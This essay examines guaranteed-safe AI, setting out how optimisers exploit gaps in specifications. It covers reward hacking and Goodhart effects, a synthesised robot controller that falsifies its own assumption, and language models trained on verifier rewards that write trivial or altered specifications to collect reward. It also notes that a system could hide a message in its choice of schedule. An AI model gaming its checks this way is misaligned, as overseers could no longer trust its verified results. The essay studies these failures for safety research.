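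Csmith found bugs in the middle section of every compiler tested except CompCert, where that section was verified. The middle section rearranges a program to make it run faster. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith couldn't find a bug that made compiled programs give wrong results, after about six years of processor time.

The result is also evidence about CompCert's specification. Csmith compared CompCert with other compilers without using CompCert's formal definition of C, so a serious mistake in that definition could have shown up as a difference in results. But Csmith didn't generate programs with strings or decimal fractions, so it provided no evidence about those parts of the language.

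John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and found no bugs in either. In the second round he also found none in GCC or LLVM's C compiler, so this round couldn't distinguish a verified compiler from heavily tested ones.

Paulson concludes from such studies that "bugs are not discovered in verified code". This is nearly right, but Verdi's memory failure shows that verified code can crash for a reason its proof doesn't cover. Paulson also reports that the developers of seL4 still test the system's timing and the code that the proof assumes is correct, and that they test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended.

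### How far does this carry over to AI?

In these systems, proofs removed the kinds of error they covered, and the remaining errors were concentrated in the specifications and assumptions the proofs relied on. This counts against the critics' strongest claim, that verification moves the difficulty without reducing it. Verdi's developers still had to get their assumptions about disks and networks right, but they no longer had to worry much about the protocol, which is usually the harder part.

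The parts of the distributed systems where the bugs occurred were also small, typically a few hundred lines of code, so Fonseca and colleagues could build a testing kit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. For an AI system that acts among people, the proof's assumptions include the world model's description of people, which nobody can test in a few months with that kind of tool.

C compilers also have the advantage of a published standard, and Yang and colleagues had ten other compilers to compare CompCert with. There is no such standard for "harm", and there are no independent implementations to compare when a case is disputed. An AI system that controls an electrical grid would be closer to a compiler in this respect.

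Developers could also learn from failures. After the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the part where the six bugs had been. Smith points out that people normally trust a program because it has worked for a long time where they use it, and that nobody could try out a missile defence system this way. A simulation doesn't help much, because its developers build it from the same model. The same difficulty applies to any AI system whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

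Chance events, such as a lost message or a crash at the wrong moment, could trigger most of the bugs in the verified systems, but one bug in Verdi was a flaw that someone would have to look for. The server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for them inside the data that clients sent, so a client who knew this could hide extra commands in a single request. A capable AI system might look for flaws like this.

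## Does a proof stop an optimiser from exploiting a flawed specification?

An AI system can find flaws in a specification without looking for them, just by comparing many plans and picking the one with the best score.

Suppose a system compares 1,000 plans for running the warehouse. The verifier accepts 900 of them, but 3 of those are harmful in a way the specification doesn't cover, such as stacking boxes in front of a fire exit. If the system picks an accepted plan at random, the chance of harm is 3/900, or about 0.33%. Now suppose the three harmful plans also score highest for deliveries per hour, because blocking the exit frees up floor space. A system that picks the best-scoring accepted plan then does harm every time. The proof is valid in both cases, because all 900 plans meet the specification.

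Weaker search carries less risk. A system that picks the best of 10 randomly drawn accepted plans does harm about 3.3% of the time, compared with about 30% for the best of 100. So a specification that caused no problems with one planner may fail with a better one.

The example assumes that the harmful plans score highest. If harm were unrelated to the score, the optimiser would be no more dangerous than the random choice. But precautions usually take time, space or money, so a plan that skips a precaution nobody required has more of these left for the task.

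High accuracy doesn't help much. If the 100 rejected plans are all harmful, the specification is right about 997 of the 1,000 plans, yet the optimiser still does harm every time. A much cruder specification might accept only 500 plans, all of them harmless, and reject the other 397 harmless plans along with the 103 harmful ones. It would be right about only 603 plans, but no optimiser could do harm by choosing from the ones it accepts.

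The cruder specification is sufficient, meaning that its pass set *P* lies inside the acceptable set *A*. Any behaviour the system picks from *P* is therefore acceptable, however hard it searches and whatever its objective. If even one behaviour in *P* lies outside *A*, there is some objective for which that behaviour scores highest, and a perfect optimiser with that objective will choose it. The high accuracy that Dalrymple and colleagues think a specification may need therefore means avoiding one kind of mistake, which is accepting something harmful.

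This result depends on the world model. If the model wrongly rates a plan as both safe and productive, the optimiser will tend to choose that plan. The same problem can arise with a neural network used to determine what counts as a person, since the optimiser may favour plans for which the network gives the wrong answer.

### What happens to the things nobody mentioned

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical reason to expect harmful plans to score well. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that mentions only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. They assume that:

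- more of any attribute is always better for the person;
- more of any mentioned attribute always raises the robot's score;
- resources are limited, so the attributes compete with one another;
- the robot keeps going until it gets as close as possible to the best attainable score.

They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly to increase a mentioned one, so the state wouldn't be final.

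Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they value the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no value can go below zero and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. The designers ask it to maximise only revenue and engagement. As it raises these two together, the total climbs to 20, when all four equal 5, and anyone who checked then would think the objective was working well. The total then falls to about 14.1, as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

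Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss has no limit when, roughly, gains in some attributes can't make up for a very large loss in another. The robot then eventually pushes the person's total below any given level, provided an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

The robot has no safety specification, but we can add one that requires a diversity score of at least 5 and have a verifier enforce it. The system then keeps diversity at exactly 5 and finishes with a total of about 17.2. It still takes well-being down to zero, because the specification covers only diversity.

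The assumption that everything competes for resources is strong. Causing most of the harms that a warehouse planner's specification leaves out may not improve its performance on its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that the person can end up better off by changing the robot's objective at regular intervals, but only if the robot accepts the changes.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

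A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ever gives a worse policy a higher score than a better one. Raising the score of a hackable proxy could therefore lead to a worse policy.

Suppose a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If it earns a point only for the attic, its reward is hackable, because it earns more by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning both of the other rooms. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, its reward is unhackable, because the reward never ranks a worse choice above a better one, even though it ignores the kitchen.

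That changes if the robot can randomise. If it tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads, it earns half a point on average. Cleaning the kitchen for certain earns it nothing, although it does twice as much cleaning.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose from all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. Restricting the choice to policies with nearly the best score doesn't help. If the system has only a finite number of policies to choose from, imperfect proxies that are unhackable always exist, though somebody still has to find one.

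They admit that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if its only mistake is to give a low score to an excellent policy that training would be unlikely to find. A robot learning to wash dishes, for example, won't learn to solve climate change. They also say that developers have usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, but they cite experiments in which optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

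*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary policy, such as typical human driving. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than that policy does. By this definition too, a proxy can be good in normal use and still fail once a system optimises for it.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to prevent hacking by limiting either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation. A gatekeeper that enforces a safety specification limits the set of policies. The task objective will usually still be hackable among the policies the gatekeeper allows. But if the safety specification is sufficient, a system that hacks its task objective may do its job badly without doing anything unacceptable.

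Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the Goodhart effect occurs, meaning that the true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised more strongly. They generated artificial worlds, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states, and optimised policies for proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. The effect occurred in 19.3% of the experiments. The rewards were random and the worlds tiny, so the percentage may not carry over to real systems.

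They explain the effect with geometry. Each policy is a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction raises both at first. But when the path reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and follow that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

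A safety specification that caps how often something happens adds another constraint. The optimiser can't exceed the cap, but it can keep optimising while staying at it, and the true reward may rise or fall as it does.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that developers can avoid the fall by stopping early, if they know an upper limit on the angle between the two directions. In the experiments, stopping early always prevented the fall but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. If the limit is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Estimating the limit also takes some independent knowledge of what people want, which is missing when a specification has a gap.

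### Blocking one plan at a time

Engineers who catch a harmful plan normally forbid it. With 1,000 plans, this works after three rounds because no harmful plans are left. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that a capable system in the real world will keep finding harmful plans that nobody has forbidden.

In its example, programmers build an AI system to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. When it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin, the programmers add a penalty for that, so it plans to use cocaine instead. They penalise the other known drugs, and it considers inventing a new one. Later it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin, and then to run an advertising campaign so that people take it voluntarily. Its last plan is to alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates,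 and by then it is too capable for the programmers to correct. Each patch leaves in place the goal that made heroin attractive, so the next-best plan tends to be similar to the forbidden one.

The argument applies only if the system searches for ways to reach a goal, if nobody can list all the alternatives, and if nobody can state exactly what is valuable. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because we can check that no other square does the same job.

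The programmers in the story use penalties, which a large enough gain can outweigh. A verified ban would rule out the forbidden plan whatever the gain. But a ban wouldn't have helped them, because the system kept avoiding whatever they had penalised and finding another plan they hadn't.

The article's evidence is thin. It points out that when a law closes a profitable loophole, people often move to a neighbouring one. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds the case of Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that played a naval wargame and several times found a nearby strategy after the rules changed.

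A critic in the comments on Arbital replies that nobody reasonable will build a system that maximises something while excluding a list of bad solutions, because such a design "looks totally doomed". That may be so, but "maximise deliveries, subject to this list of verified prohibitions" is quite close to that design. Arbital recommends listing the approved strategies instead, much as a biosafety board could list the DNA sequences that a machine may make.

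### Controllers that break their own assumptions

Formal methods researchers have run into the same trouble without any machine learning. In reactive synthesis, an engineer writes a specification and a tool constructs a controller that provably meets it. Like other verification theorems, the specification is usually conditional on the environment:

*A* ⇒ *G*

where *A* is now an assumption about the environment and *G* is what the controller guarantees. An implication is true whenever its first part is false. A controller can therefore meet the specification by making the assumption false.

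*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze of six cells. The robots can't share a cell. Walls separate the top and bottom rows on the left and right, so the robots can only cross between rows in the middle.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Our robot's goal | | Other robot's goal |
| Bottom | Other robot's start and goal | | Our robot's start and goal |

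Our robot has to keep visiting its two corners forever. It couldn't do that if the other robot parked in the middle, so the engineer adds the assumption that the other robot keeps visiting its own two corners. A sensible controller would wait for the other robot to pass and then take its turn.

Slugs, a synthesis tool, produced a different controller. Our robot waits until the other one has gone up, then moves to the bottom left corner and stays there. The other robot can never visit that corner again, so the assumption is false and our robot no longer has to guarantee anything. If the other robot doesn't set off at once, our robot parks in the middle instead. The controller meets its specification, although neither robot can do its job any more.

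Slugs only had to find a strategy that satisfied the formula, with no score to maximise. According to Majumdar and colleagues, synthesis tools regularly produce controllers like the one it found. So a gap in the specification can lead to a bad plan even when nothing rewards that plan.

Majumdar and colleagues also require that the other robot always still have some way to fulfil the assumption. They call a strategy that meets this requirement non-conflicting. Their algorithm finds one if it exists, and its running time grows no faster with problem size than the standard method's. Engineers can't get the same result by adding another property of individual runs, because the requirement concerns what the other robot could still have done as well as what happened.

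Others have tried different repairs. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) proposes that a controller should, if possible, let or help the environment fulfil the assumptions. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) arranges degrees of cooperation in a hierarchy but still puts correctness first. Earlier, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann looked for the weakest assumption that makes a specification achievable and constrains only the environment, in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008).

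The non-conflicting requirement rules out a whole type of cheating, which is much better than forbidding bad plans one at a time. But researchers came up with it only after seeing controllers that had valid proofs but weren't what anybody wanted. The requirement also doesn't help if the assumption is false for other reasons. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) assumed that turning would always give the forklift's distance sensor a clear view, but when the forklift turned in a corner of the room, it faced another wall and stopped.

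### Training a model to satisfy a verifier

A model is more likely to exploit a flawed specification when developers use the verifier to reward it during training. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, train language models with such rewards and warn that a model can raise its reward by "changing the question". It can exclude difficult inputs or assume the result, as the coding agents that write their own specifications do, or it can weaken what the program must guarantee.

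During training, the model in *Re:Form* (2025) learned to collect its reward by writing weak specifications that were trivial to verify. *SpecRL* (2026) describes how a model can score higher with an empty specification that passes than with a serious one whose proof fails, so its method gives trivial specifications no reward.

Ma and colleagues fix the specification in advance and add an audit that can penalise a program even if it passes the verifier. A fully verified program scores between 2 and 3 if the specification is intact, but between −1 and 0 if the model has altered it. An honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A model that assumes what it should have proved gets −2 or less, which is worse than the −1.5 for submitting nothing. After training with this reward, their largest model produced accepted code and proofs for 93.5% of the test problems from DafnyBench, a collection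 of verified programs, up from 66.1%.

The audit keeps the model from editing the specification, but it can't establish whether the specification is correct. In another experiment, the model had to fix faults in real Python projects and also write a program that described the correct behaviour and could be formally verified. With help from a second model trained to write proofs, this program passed verification in up to 88.1% of cases, while the fix passed the project's hidden tests in at most 72.5%. This doesn't show that the model was exploiting anything, because the proof didn't cover the fix. But the verification scores alone would have made the fixes look better than they were.

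### Do bounded specifications relieve the pressure?

Much of the theory about proxies concerns rewards, which can be open-ended, so a system can always gain more. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a safety specification, by contrast, must not contain unbounded evaluations of the state of the world, because a system should be able to satisfy it completely "in order to relieve optimisation pressure".

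They are right about the pressure that comes from the specification itself. If the owner tells the robot to keep as far away from people as it can, it always has a reason to go farther and might end up locking the workers out, whereas if told to keep 2.1 metres away, it gains nothing by going to 2.2.

But a bound alone isn't enough, because a system that has to make contact "as unlikely as possible" may always find another precaution to take, even though a probability can't exceed 100%. A requirement to be "at least 99.99% likely to avoid contact" gives it a point at which it can stop.

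A larger difficulty is that nobody buys a delivery robot just to avoid touching people. The owner wants deliveries, so the system has to

maximise *R*(π) subject to ψ(π, *m*) ≥ *c*

where *R* is the task score of policy π, ψ measures how well the policy satisfies the specification in world model *m*, and *c* is the required level. Once the policy reaches *c*, the specification exerts no more pressure. The task score still does, and it favours whichever permitted plans deliver the most, whether or not people would accept them. In the example with 1,000 plans, the specification was bounded and the chosen plan satisfied it completely, and the optimiser did harm every time.

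The warehouse robot has to stop whenever someone comes within 2.1 metres, so it delivers more if people stay out of its way. A planner might learn to drive the robot straight at workers and brake at the last permitted moment, because this makes them start avoiding the aisle. Deliveries then go up without the robot ever touching anyone.

The owner could also bound the task by asking for 200 deliveries per shift. The system then has no reason to prefer the most extreme plan over any other that reaches 200. How much this helps depends on how the system chooses among those plans and how many of them are harmful. Skalse and colleagues mention quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of a set of ordinary plans. If a quantilizer chooses from the top 10% of the 900 accepted plans, the chance of harm is 3 in 90, or about 3.3%. Choosing from the top 1% gives a higher score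 on average, but raises the chance of harm to 3 in 9, or about 33%.

Guaranteed safe AI is supposed to cover systems whose inner workings nobody understands. Such a system might have a goal that nobody gave it and use that goal to choose among the plans that pass verification. Bounding the specification and the task wouldn't prevent this. A sufficient specification would still prevent harm if the world model is right, because every plan that passes would be acceptable.

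## Can a specification forbid harm without describing human values?

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI think people can write a sufficient specification without describing everything humans value, much as a landowner can build a shed without knowing exactly where his land ends, as long as he builds well inside it.

A cautious rule can also avoid terms that nobody knows how to define. A neural network may label a worker in a bulky costume as a pallet, so a rule about people wouldn't protect him. But the owner could make the robot keep clear of every object that isn't on its map of the shelves. It would sometimes stop for a stray box, but it would also stop for the worker, and nobody would have to define "person". Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that engineers can define safety for a whole self-driving car even when they can't define what it means for its software to recognise objects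 correctly.

Ammann gives an example from biology. Predicting how ill a virus would make somebody is hopelessly complicated. To show that it can't infect people at all, she argues, you only have to check that no pairing of one of its proteins with a protein on the surface of human cells would let it in. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. But it covers only the infection of humans, so a virus that destroys wheat would pass.

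### Reaching a goal while avoiding harm

Ammann would specify the system's task separately from the states it must not enter. The result is a reach-avoid problem, in which the system has to reach a goal without entering any forbidden state.

For the warehouse robot, let *x*ₜ be the state of the warehouse at time *t*, meaning the position and speed of the robot and of everybody in the building. The goal set *G* contains the states in which the parcel is at the packing table. The forbidden set *F* contains the states in which the robot is moving and its distance from somebody is zero. A policy solves the problem within *N* seconds if, whatever the people in the world model do, there is a time *t* ≤ *N* such that

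*x*ₜ ∈ *G*, and *x*ₛ ∉ *F* for every *s* ≤ *t*

No policy solves this version, because the people in the model can walk wherever they like and one may stand in the aisle until time runs out. The owner can keep the proof about *F* and weaken the one about *G*, for example by assuming that nobody blocks an aisle for more than a minute. It makes sense to put more effort into *F*, where a mistake gets people hurt, than into *G*, where a mistake makes parcels late.

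The formula also stops applying once the parcel arrives, so a robot that hits someone on its way back still satisfies it. The owner has to extend the ban to the whole shift.

Suppose *F* also contains the states in which the robot stands still within two metres of a fire exit. If a worker walks up to the robot while it is passing an exit, it may neither keep moving nor stop. The robot can be sure of avoiding this conflict only if it never goes near an exit. It may have to take a detour, but the rule is short and works for floods and gas leaks as well as for fires. The owner could write it without a theory of emergencies, knowing only that people must be able to get out, which hardly anyone would dispute.

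Electrical power is a more ambitious case. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview with Ammann and her co-author Ben Goldhaber on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goldhaber imagines an AI system whose plans must keep power infrastructure within set tolerances, with a verified failure probability of perhaps one in a million.

### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has suggested that a similar approach could protect humanity as a whole. He calls this the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions) in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), which he wrote as davidad. He has since called that draft largely outdated, and now pursues the idea at a British government research agency.

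A trajectory is a record of what happens in the world model over a finite time. The hypothesis is that there are some features, which humans can understand, that each give every trajectory a score of zero or less, such that:

- if all the scores are close to zero, humanity is very probably safe from extinction and comparable disasters;
- a system can, with high probability, bring all the scores close to zero using technology within scientific reach.

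A feature of this kind might be a floor. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a recommender system, the designers could score well-being, *w*, as

min(0, *w* − 4)

The score is zero whenever *w* is at least 4, so the system gains nothing by raising *w* further. If diversity has the same floor and the system maximises revenue and engagement, the total is about 19.7 out of a possible 20, compared with 17.2 when only diversity had a floor. The designers need a complete list of what matters, but they don't need to know the relative worth of each item.

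They may set floors that no system can meet all at once. Four floors of 6 would require the squares of the four values to add up to at least 144, but the limit is 100. Somebody then has to decide which floor to lower, which does require comparing the items.

The property davidad is looking for, which he calls *Q*, would guarantee that humanity survives. Any trajectory that satisfied every principle humanity would endorse on full reflection would also satisfy *Q*, but *Q* could still permit a great deal that people would find unacceptable.

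He also wants *Q* to secure a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everybody to keep at least their previous standard of living. This goes well beyond not killing people. Somebody must decide what a standard of living includes, and whether a dictator may keep his palaces.

He compares such specifications to laws, which clearly prohibit some of the worst behaviour and seem to have done a lot of good. But judges interpret laws and parliaments amend them, whereas a proof checker applies a specification exactly as written.

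If one of his hypotheses is false, davidad expects people to find out before deployment, so that the plan fails without causing a catastrophe. That seems right if the scores are unattainable, because no policy will then pass the verifier. But if good scores don't make humanity safe, a policy may score perfectly and still lead to disaster, perhaps through something that no feature measures, or after the trajectory ends. His plan includes AI services that look for trajectories that people would hate but that meet the current requirements. This search may well find many of them, but nothing guarantees that it finds the worst.

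None of this removes values from the problem, and davidad doesn't claim that it does. In his scheme, a superintelligent system may argue only that its plan meets the specification. He writes in a comment that there is "nothing normative in such an argument", because people argue about values before or while they draft the specification. He hopes they will have to agree on much less than human values as a whole.

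### Respect for boundaries

One candidate for *Q* is a rule to defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes him calling it his current favourite and "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic as 'human values'". A boundary separates the inside of a living system from its surroundings. Examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard and a national border.

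Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, gives a mathematical definition. He divides the world into the system's interior *V*, its actions *U*, its senses *S* and the environment *E*. At each moment he measures what he calls infiltration, which we can write as

I(*V*′, *U*′ ; *E* | *V*, *U*, *S*)

where a dash marks the state one moment later. This is how much the environment tells us about the person's next internal state and actions, beyond what the person's present state and senses already tell us. If infiltration is zero, the outside world affects the person only through the senses. A shout reaches a worker through his ears and adds nothing to it, while a knife affects his insides directly.

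Critch expects people to agree on boundaries more easily than on more idiosyncratic preferences, because information and causation mean much the same to everybody, though he calls this speculation.

The measure misses some serious harms. A swindler who talks a pensioner out of her savings affects her only through her eyes and ears, so infiltration can be zero. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, an online dialogue, Dalrymple agrees that a specification would need separate clauses for things like clean water and clean air. He doesn't expect the rule to prevent deaths from cancer, which develops inside the boundary, but he thinks it would work for violence and pandemics.

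A boundary rule can also forbid things that people want. A surgeon cuts through a patient's skin to remove a tumour, and a system that enforced boundaries too strictly would stop the operation. Since humanity would presumably endorse surgery on full reflection, a rule that forbids it can't be *Q*.

The obvious remedy is consent. Critch describes two single-celled organisms that open up to exchange DNA. Each crosses the other's boundary, but this isn't a violation as long as each opens up according to its own way of making decisions. Dalrymple says in the dialogue that a full theory of such "boundary protocols" would be better than his own version, but he doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

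Somebody also has to choose which boundaries count. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* guesses that natural boundaries may be enough for preserving life, but easily finds hard cases, such as when a baby gets a boundary of its own, whether euthanasia is always a violation, and how much alcohol you can serve somebody before you violate their boundary. Measuring mutual information more accurately won't settle these questions.

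### A backup that can always recover

Ammann also argues that people may not need to specify a general notion of safety, because they could instead prove that a system stays in states from which a backup can recover it.

Engineers already use this idea to run controllers they can't prove safe. In the traditional simplex architecture, an advanced controller runs the machine, and a decision module switches control to a simpler backup when necessary. Engineers certify the backup and the decision module in advance, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017).

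The black-box version of Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, doesn't require a certified backup. Both controllers can be neural networks with bugs, and only the decision module has to be right. It works as follows:

1. The advanced controller outputs its next command.
2. The backup controller produces a plan that starts with this command and is meant to bring the machine to safety.
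3. The decision module checks whether the plan keeps the machine in admissible states forever, whatever disturbances the model allows. If it does, the module stores the plan. If it doesn't, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the plan it already had.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest for the next step.

Suppose the warehouse robot goes through these steps every 0.2 seconds, and the nearest worker is 3 metres away. The backup's plan is to drive on for one step and then brake. Robot and worker together can cover at most 2.075 metres before the robot stops, so the decision module accepts the plan. In the worst case, the gap has shrunk to 2.3 metres by the next step, and the module accepts again. One step later the gap is 1.6 metres, so the module rejects the new plan. The robot instead follows the rest of the last accepted plan, which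 is to brake at once. Braking takes half a second, in which the two can cover at most 1.375 metres, so the robot stops at least 22.5 centimetres from the worker.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that a machine that starts with a safe stored plan stays safe whatever the two controllers do, because the decision module replaces that plan only with another safe one. In their simulations, neural networks caused a collision when they controlled F-16 aircraft directly. With the architecture in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

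Ammann describes the method a little differently, as verifying that the advanced controller keeps the system recoverable over a short time, perhaps two steps. Either way, verification is much easier because nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is safe in general.

A command is recoverable if a permanently safe plan can follow it, and a plan is permanently safe if it keeps the machine in admissible states. Somebody still has to write down which states are admissible, so this approach doesn't help as much with the specification. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop, a drone could go to the nearest emergency landing site, and fast aircraft could fly in separate circles until a human steps in.

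These are usually good choices, but pulling over is a bad one if the passenger is having a heart attack, and aircraft run out of fuel. The warehouse robot's safe plan is to stand still, and it did so in front of the fire exit. An electrical grid could fall back on switching everything off, which may protect the equipment but also cuts power to hospitals.

### Rules that don't mention harm

Dalrymple and colleagues cite other conservative proposals, which require that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world, or no incentive to learn about it. For example, a forecasting system might earn points only on days when nobody reads its forecast, so it can't raise its score by writing forecasts that change what people do.

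A rule like this needs hardly any knowledge of values, but it has drawbacks. The forecaster's owner has to leave some forecasts unread, and a delivery robot can't do its job without changing where the parcels are. A robot with no reason to find anything out would also have no reason to check for people in the aisle.

The rule also does not exclude all harm. A forecaster with no incentive to start a bank run may still start one if its honest prediction of trouble frightens the bank's customers.

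Ammann suggests restricting how much a system can choose. A system that can pick any of 1,024 valid schedules can hide a 10-bit message in its choice. If it must also prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This limits hidden messages, but the only correct answer may itself be harmful. For example, if the task is to find the fastest schedule, that schedule may leave boxes in front of the fire exit.

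Dalrymple and colleagues also see value in rules that make a system safer without making it safe, such as a requirement that it cooperate when its creators try to correct it. But the creators still have to notice the problem in time and know what to correct.

### Does avoiding catastrophe take less knowledge of values?

Forbidding harm takes less specification than describing human values. People who disagree about religion, taxes and how to live nearly all want to avoid a deadly pandemic, and the list of such disasters is fairly short. A specification can forbid them without ranking the good outcomes.

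But a short list can leave a lot unsaid. When parents give a babysitter a few things to avoid, the list works because she already knows a great deal that isn't on it. A specification for a machine that lacks this knowledge tends to grow. Dalrymple and colleagues' example specification for DNA synthesis has to reject dangerous sequences, but also accept those "conducive to human health and flourishing". They had a reason to add the second requirement, since a machine that rejected everything would be useless, but defining "flourishing" involves much of the description of human values that a conservative specification was supposed to avoid.

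Side effects raise a similar problem. A commenter on davidad's 2022 post illustrates part of the plan with an AI that must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. The theorem to prove is that the AI's policy does this with high probability and "has no other high-level effect". Any such policy uses electricity, warms the room and makes some noise, so the people who build the world model have to decide which effects are high-level enough to count. They can hardly do that without considering which effects matter to people.

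Bans can also conflict with one another. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" in which some rules take priority over others, so a car might cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist. Somebody has to set those priorities. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* points out that killing Hitler in 1940 would have violated his boundaries. Someone replying wonders whether the rule should be to minimise violations overall, and admits with some distaste that this gets very close to utilitarianism. Such a rule would also need a way to weigh one violation against another.

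Even a single ban involves a trade-off when it is stated as a probability. Almost anything a powerful system does slightly changes the chance of a pandemic, so a specification that allowed no increase would forbid nearly everything. Setting a limit of one in a million means accepting that much risk for the sake of what the system can do.

Harm through inaction is even harder to forbid. The commenter who brought up Hitler also imagines an AI that automates the economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. This AI has not crossed anyone's boundary. The reply is that an AI that promised to support people would be stealing from them by stopping. That helps only if the AI made such a promise and the specification covers it.

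A ban on letting people die would cover the case without a promise, but it would also make the system responsible for deaths it had nothing to do with. For an initial period, davidad would score only the difference the system's own actions make. That requires specifying what would have happened without those actions, and whether the comparison is with a world in which the machines keep running or one in which nobody built them.

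A conservative specification is easiest to write while people can manage without the system. If a delivery robot stops for an afternoon, for example, some parcels arrive late. As people come to depend on a system, it has fewer harmless states to fall back on.

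## How can harm be defined precisely enough to prove its absence?

A patient takes a drug and dies a week later. He is worse off than before he took it, but he might have died sooner without it. Whether the drug harmed him depends on whether we compare his death with his health before the treatment, what would have happened without the drug, what would have happened on the best available drug, or what a patient in his condition could reasonably expect. These comparisons can give different answers, so anyone who writes "never harm a patient" into a safety specification has to choose a baseline, meaning the state or course of events to compare the outcome with.

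### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted definition in philosophy, by which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. They compare an action *a* with a default action *ā*, such as giving no treatment. The expected harm is

*h*(*a*) = E[max(0, *U*(*ā*) − *U*(*a*))]

where *U*(*a*) measures how well off a person is after *a*, and *U*(*ā*) how well off the same person would have been after the default. Taking the maximum with zero leaves out the gains, so one patient's recovery can't cancel another's death. Swapping the two terms gives the expected benefit, and benefit minus harm equals the change in average welfare.

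Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment A cures 60% of those who would otherwise die and has no effect on anyone else. Treatment B cures 80% of all patients and kills the other 20%, who turn out to be allergic to it. The survival rate on A is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%, the same as on B.

If the default is no treatment, and survival counts as 1 and death as 0, then A's expected harm is zero because it kills nobody who would have lived. B kills everyone with the allergy, including people who would have recovered without treatment. If the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered and those who wouldn't, allergic patients who would have recovered make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of all patients. Richens and colleagues get the same figure from the same assumption.

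| | Survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | | |
| Treatment A | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment B | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Richens and colleagues suggest that a system should maximise *U* − λ*h*, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm. The system then prefers A to B for any λ above zero. If A runs out, it still prefers B to no treatment as long as λ is below 3, because 0.8 − 0.1λ is then more than 0.5. A specification that forbade all harm would rule out B whatever the alternative.

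A penalty on harm can still allow a lot of it. In another of their examples, Alice has an investment with an expected return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the trade if the penalty's weight, λ, is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, which also multiplies any loss by 20. If it were required to cause no harm, it could only make the trade or do nothing.

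They also applied the formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a statistical model built from clinical trials. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day. A lower dose cut the expected harm by 90% but the average improvement by only 2%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have done without the drug, which no trial measured.

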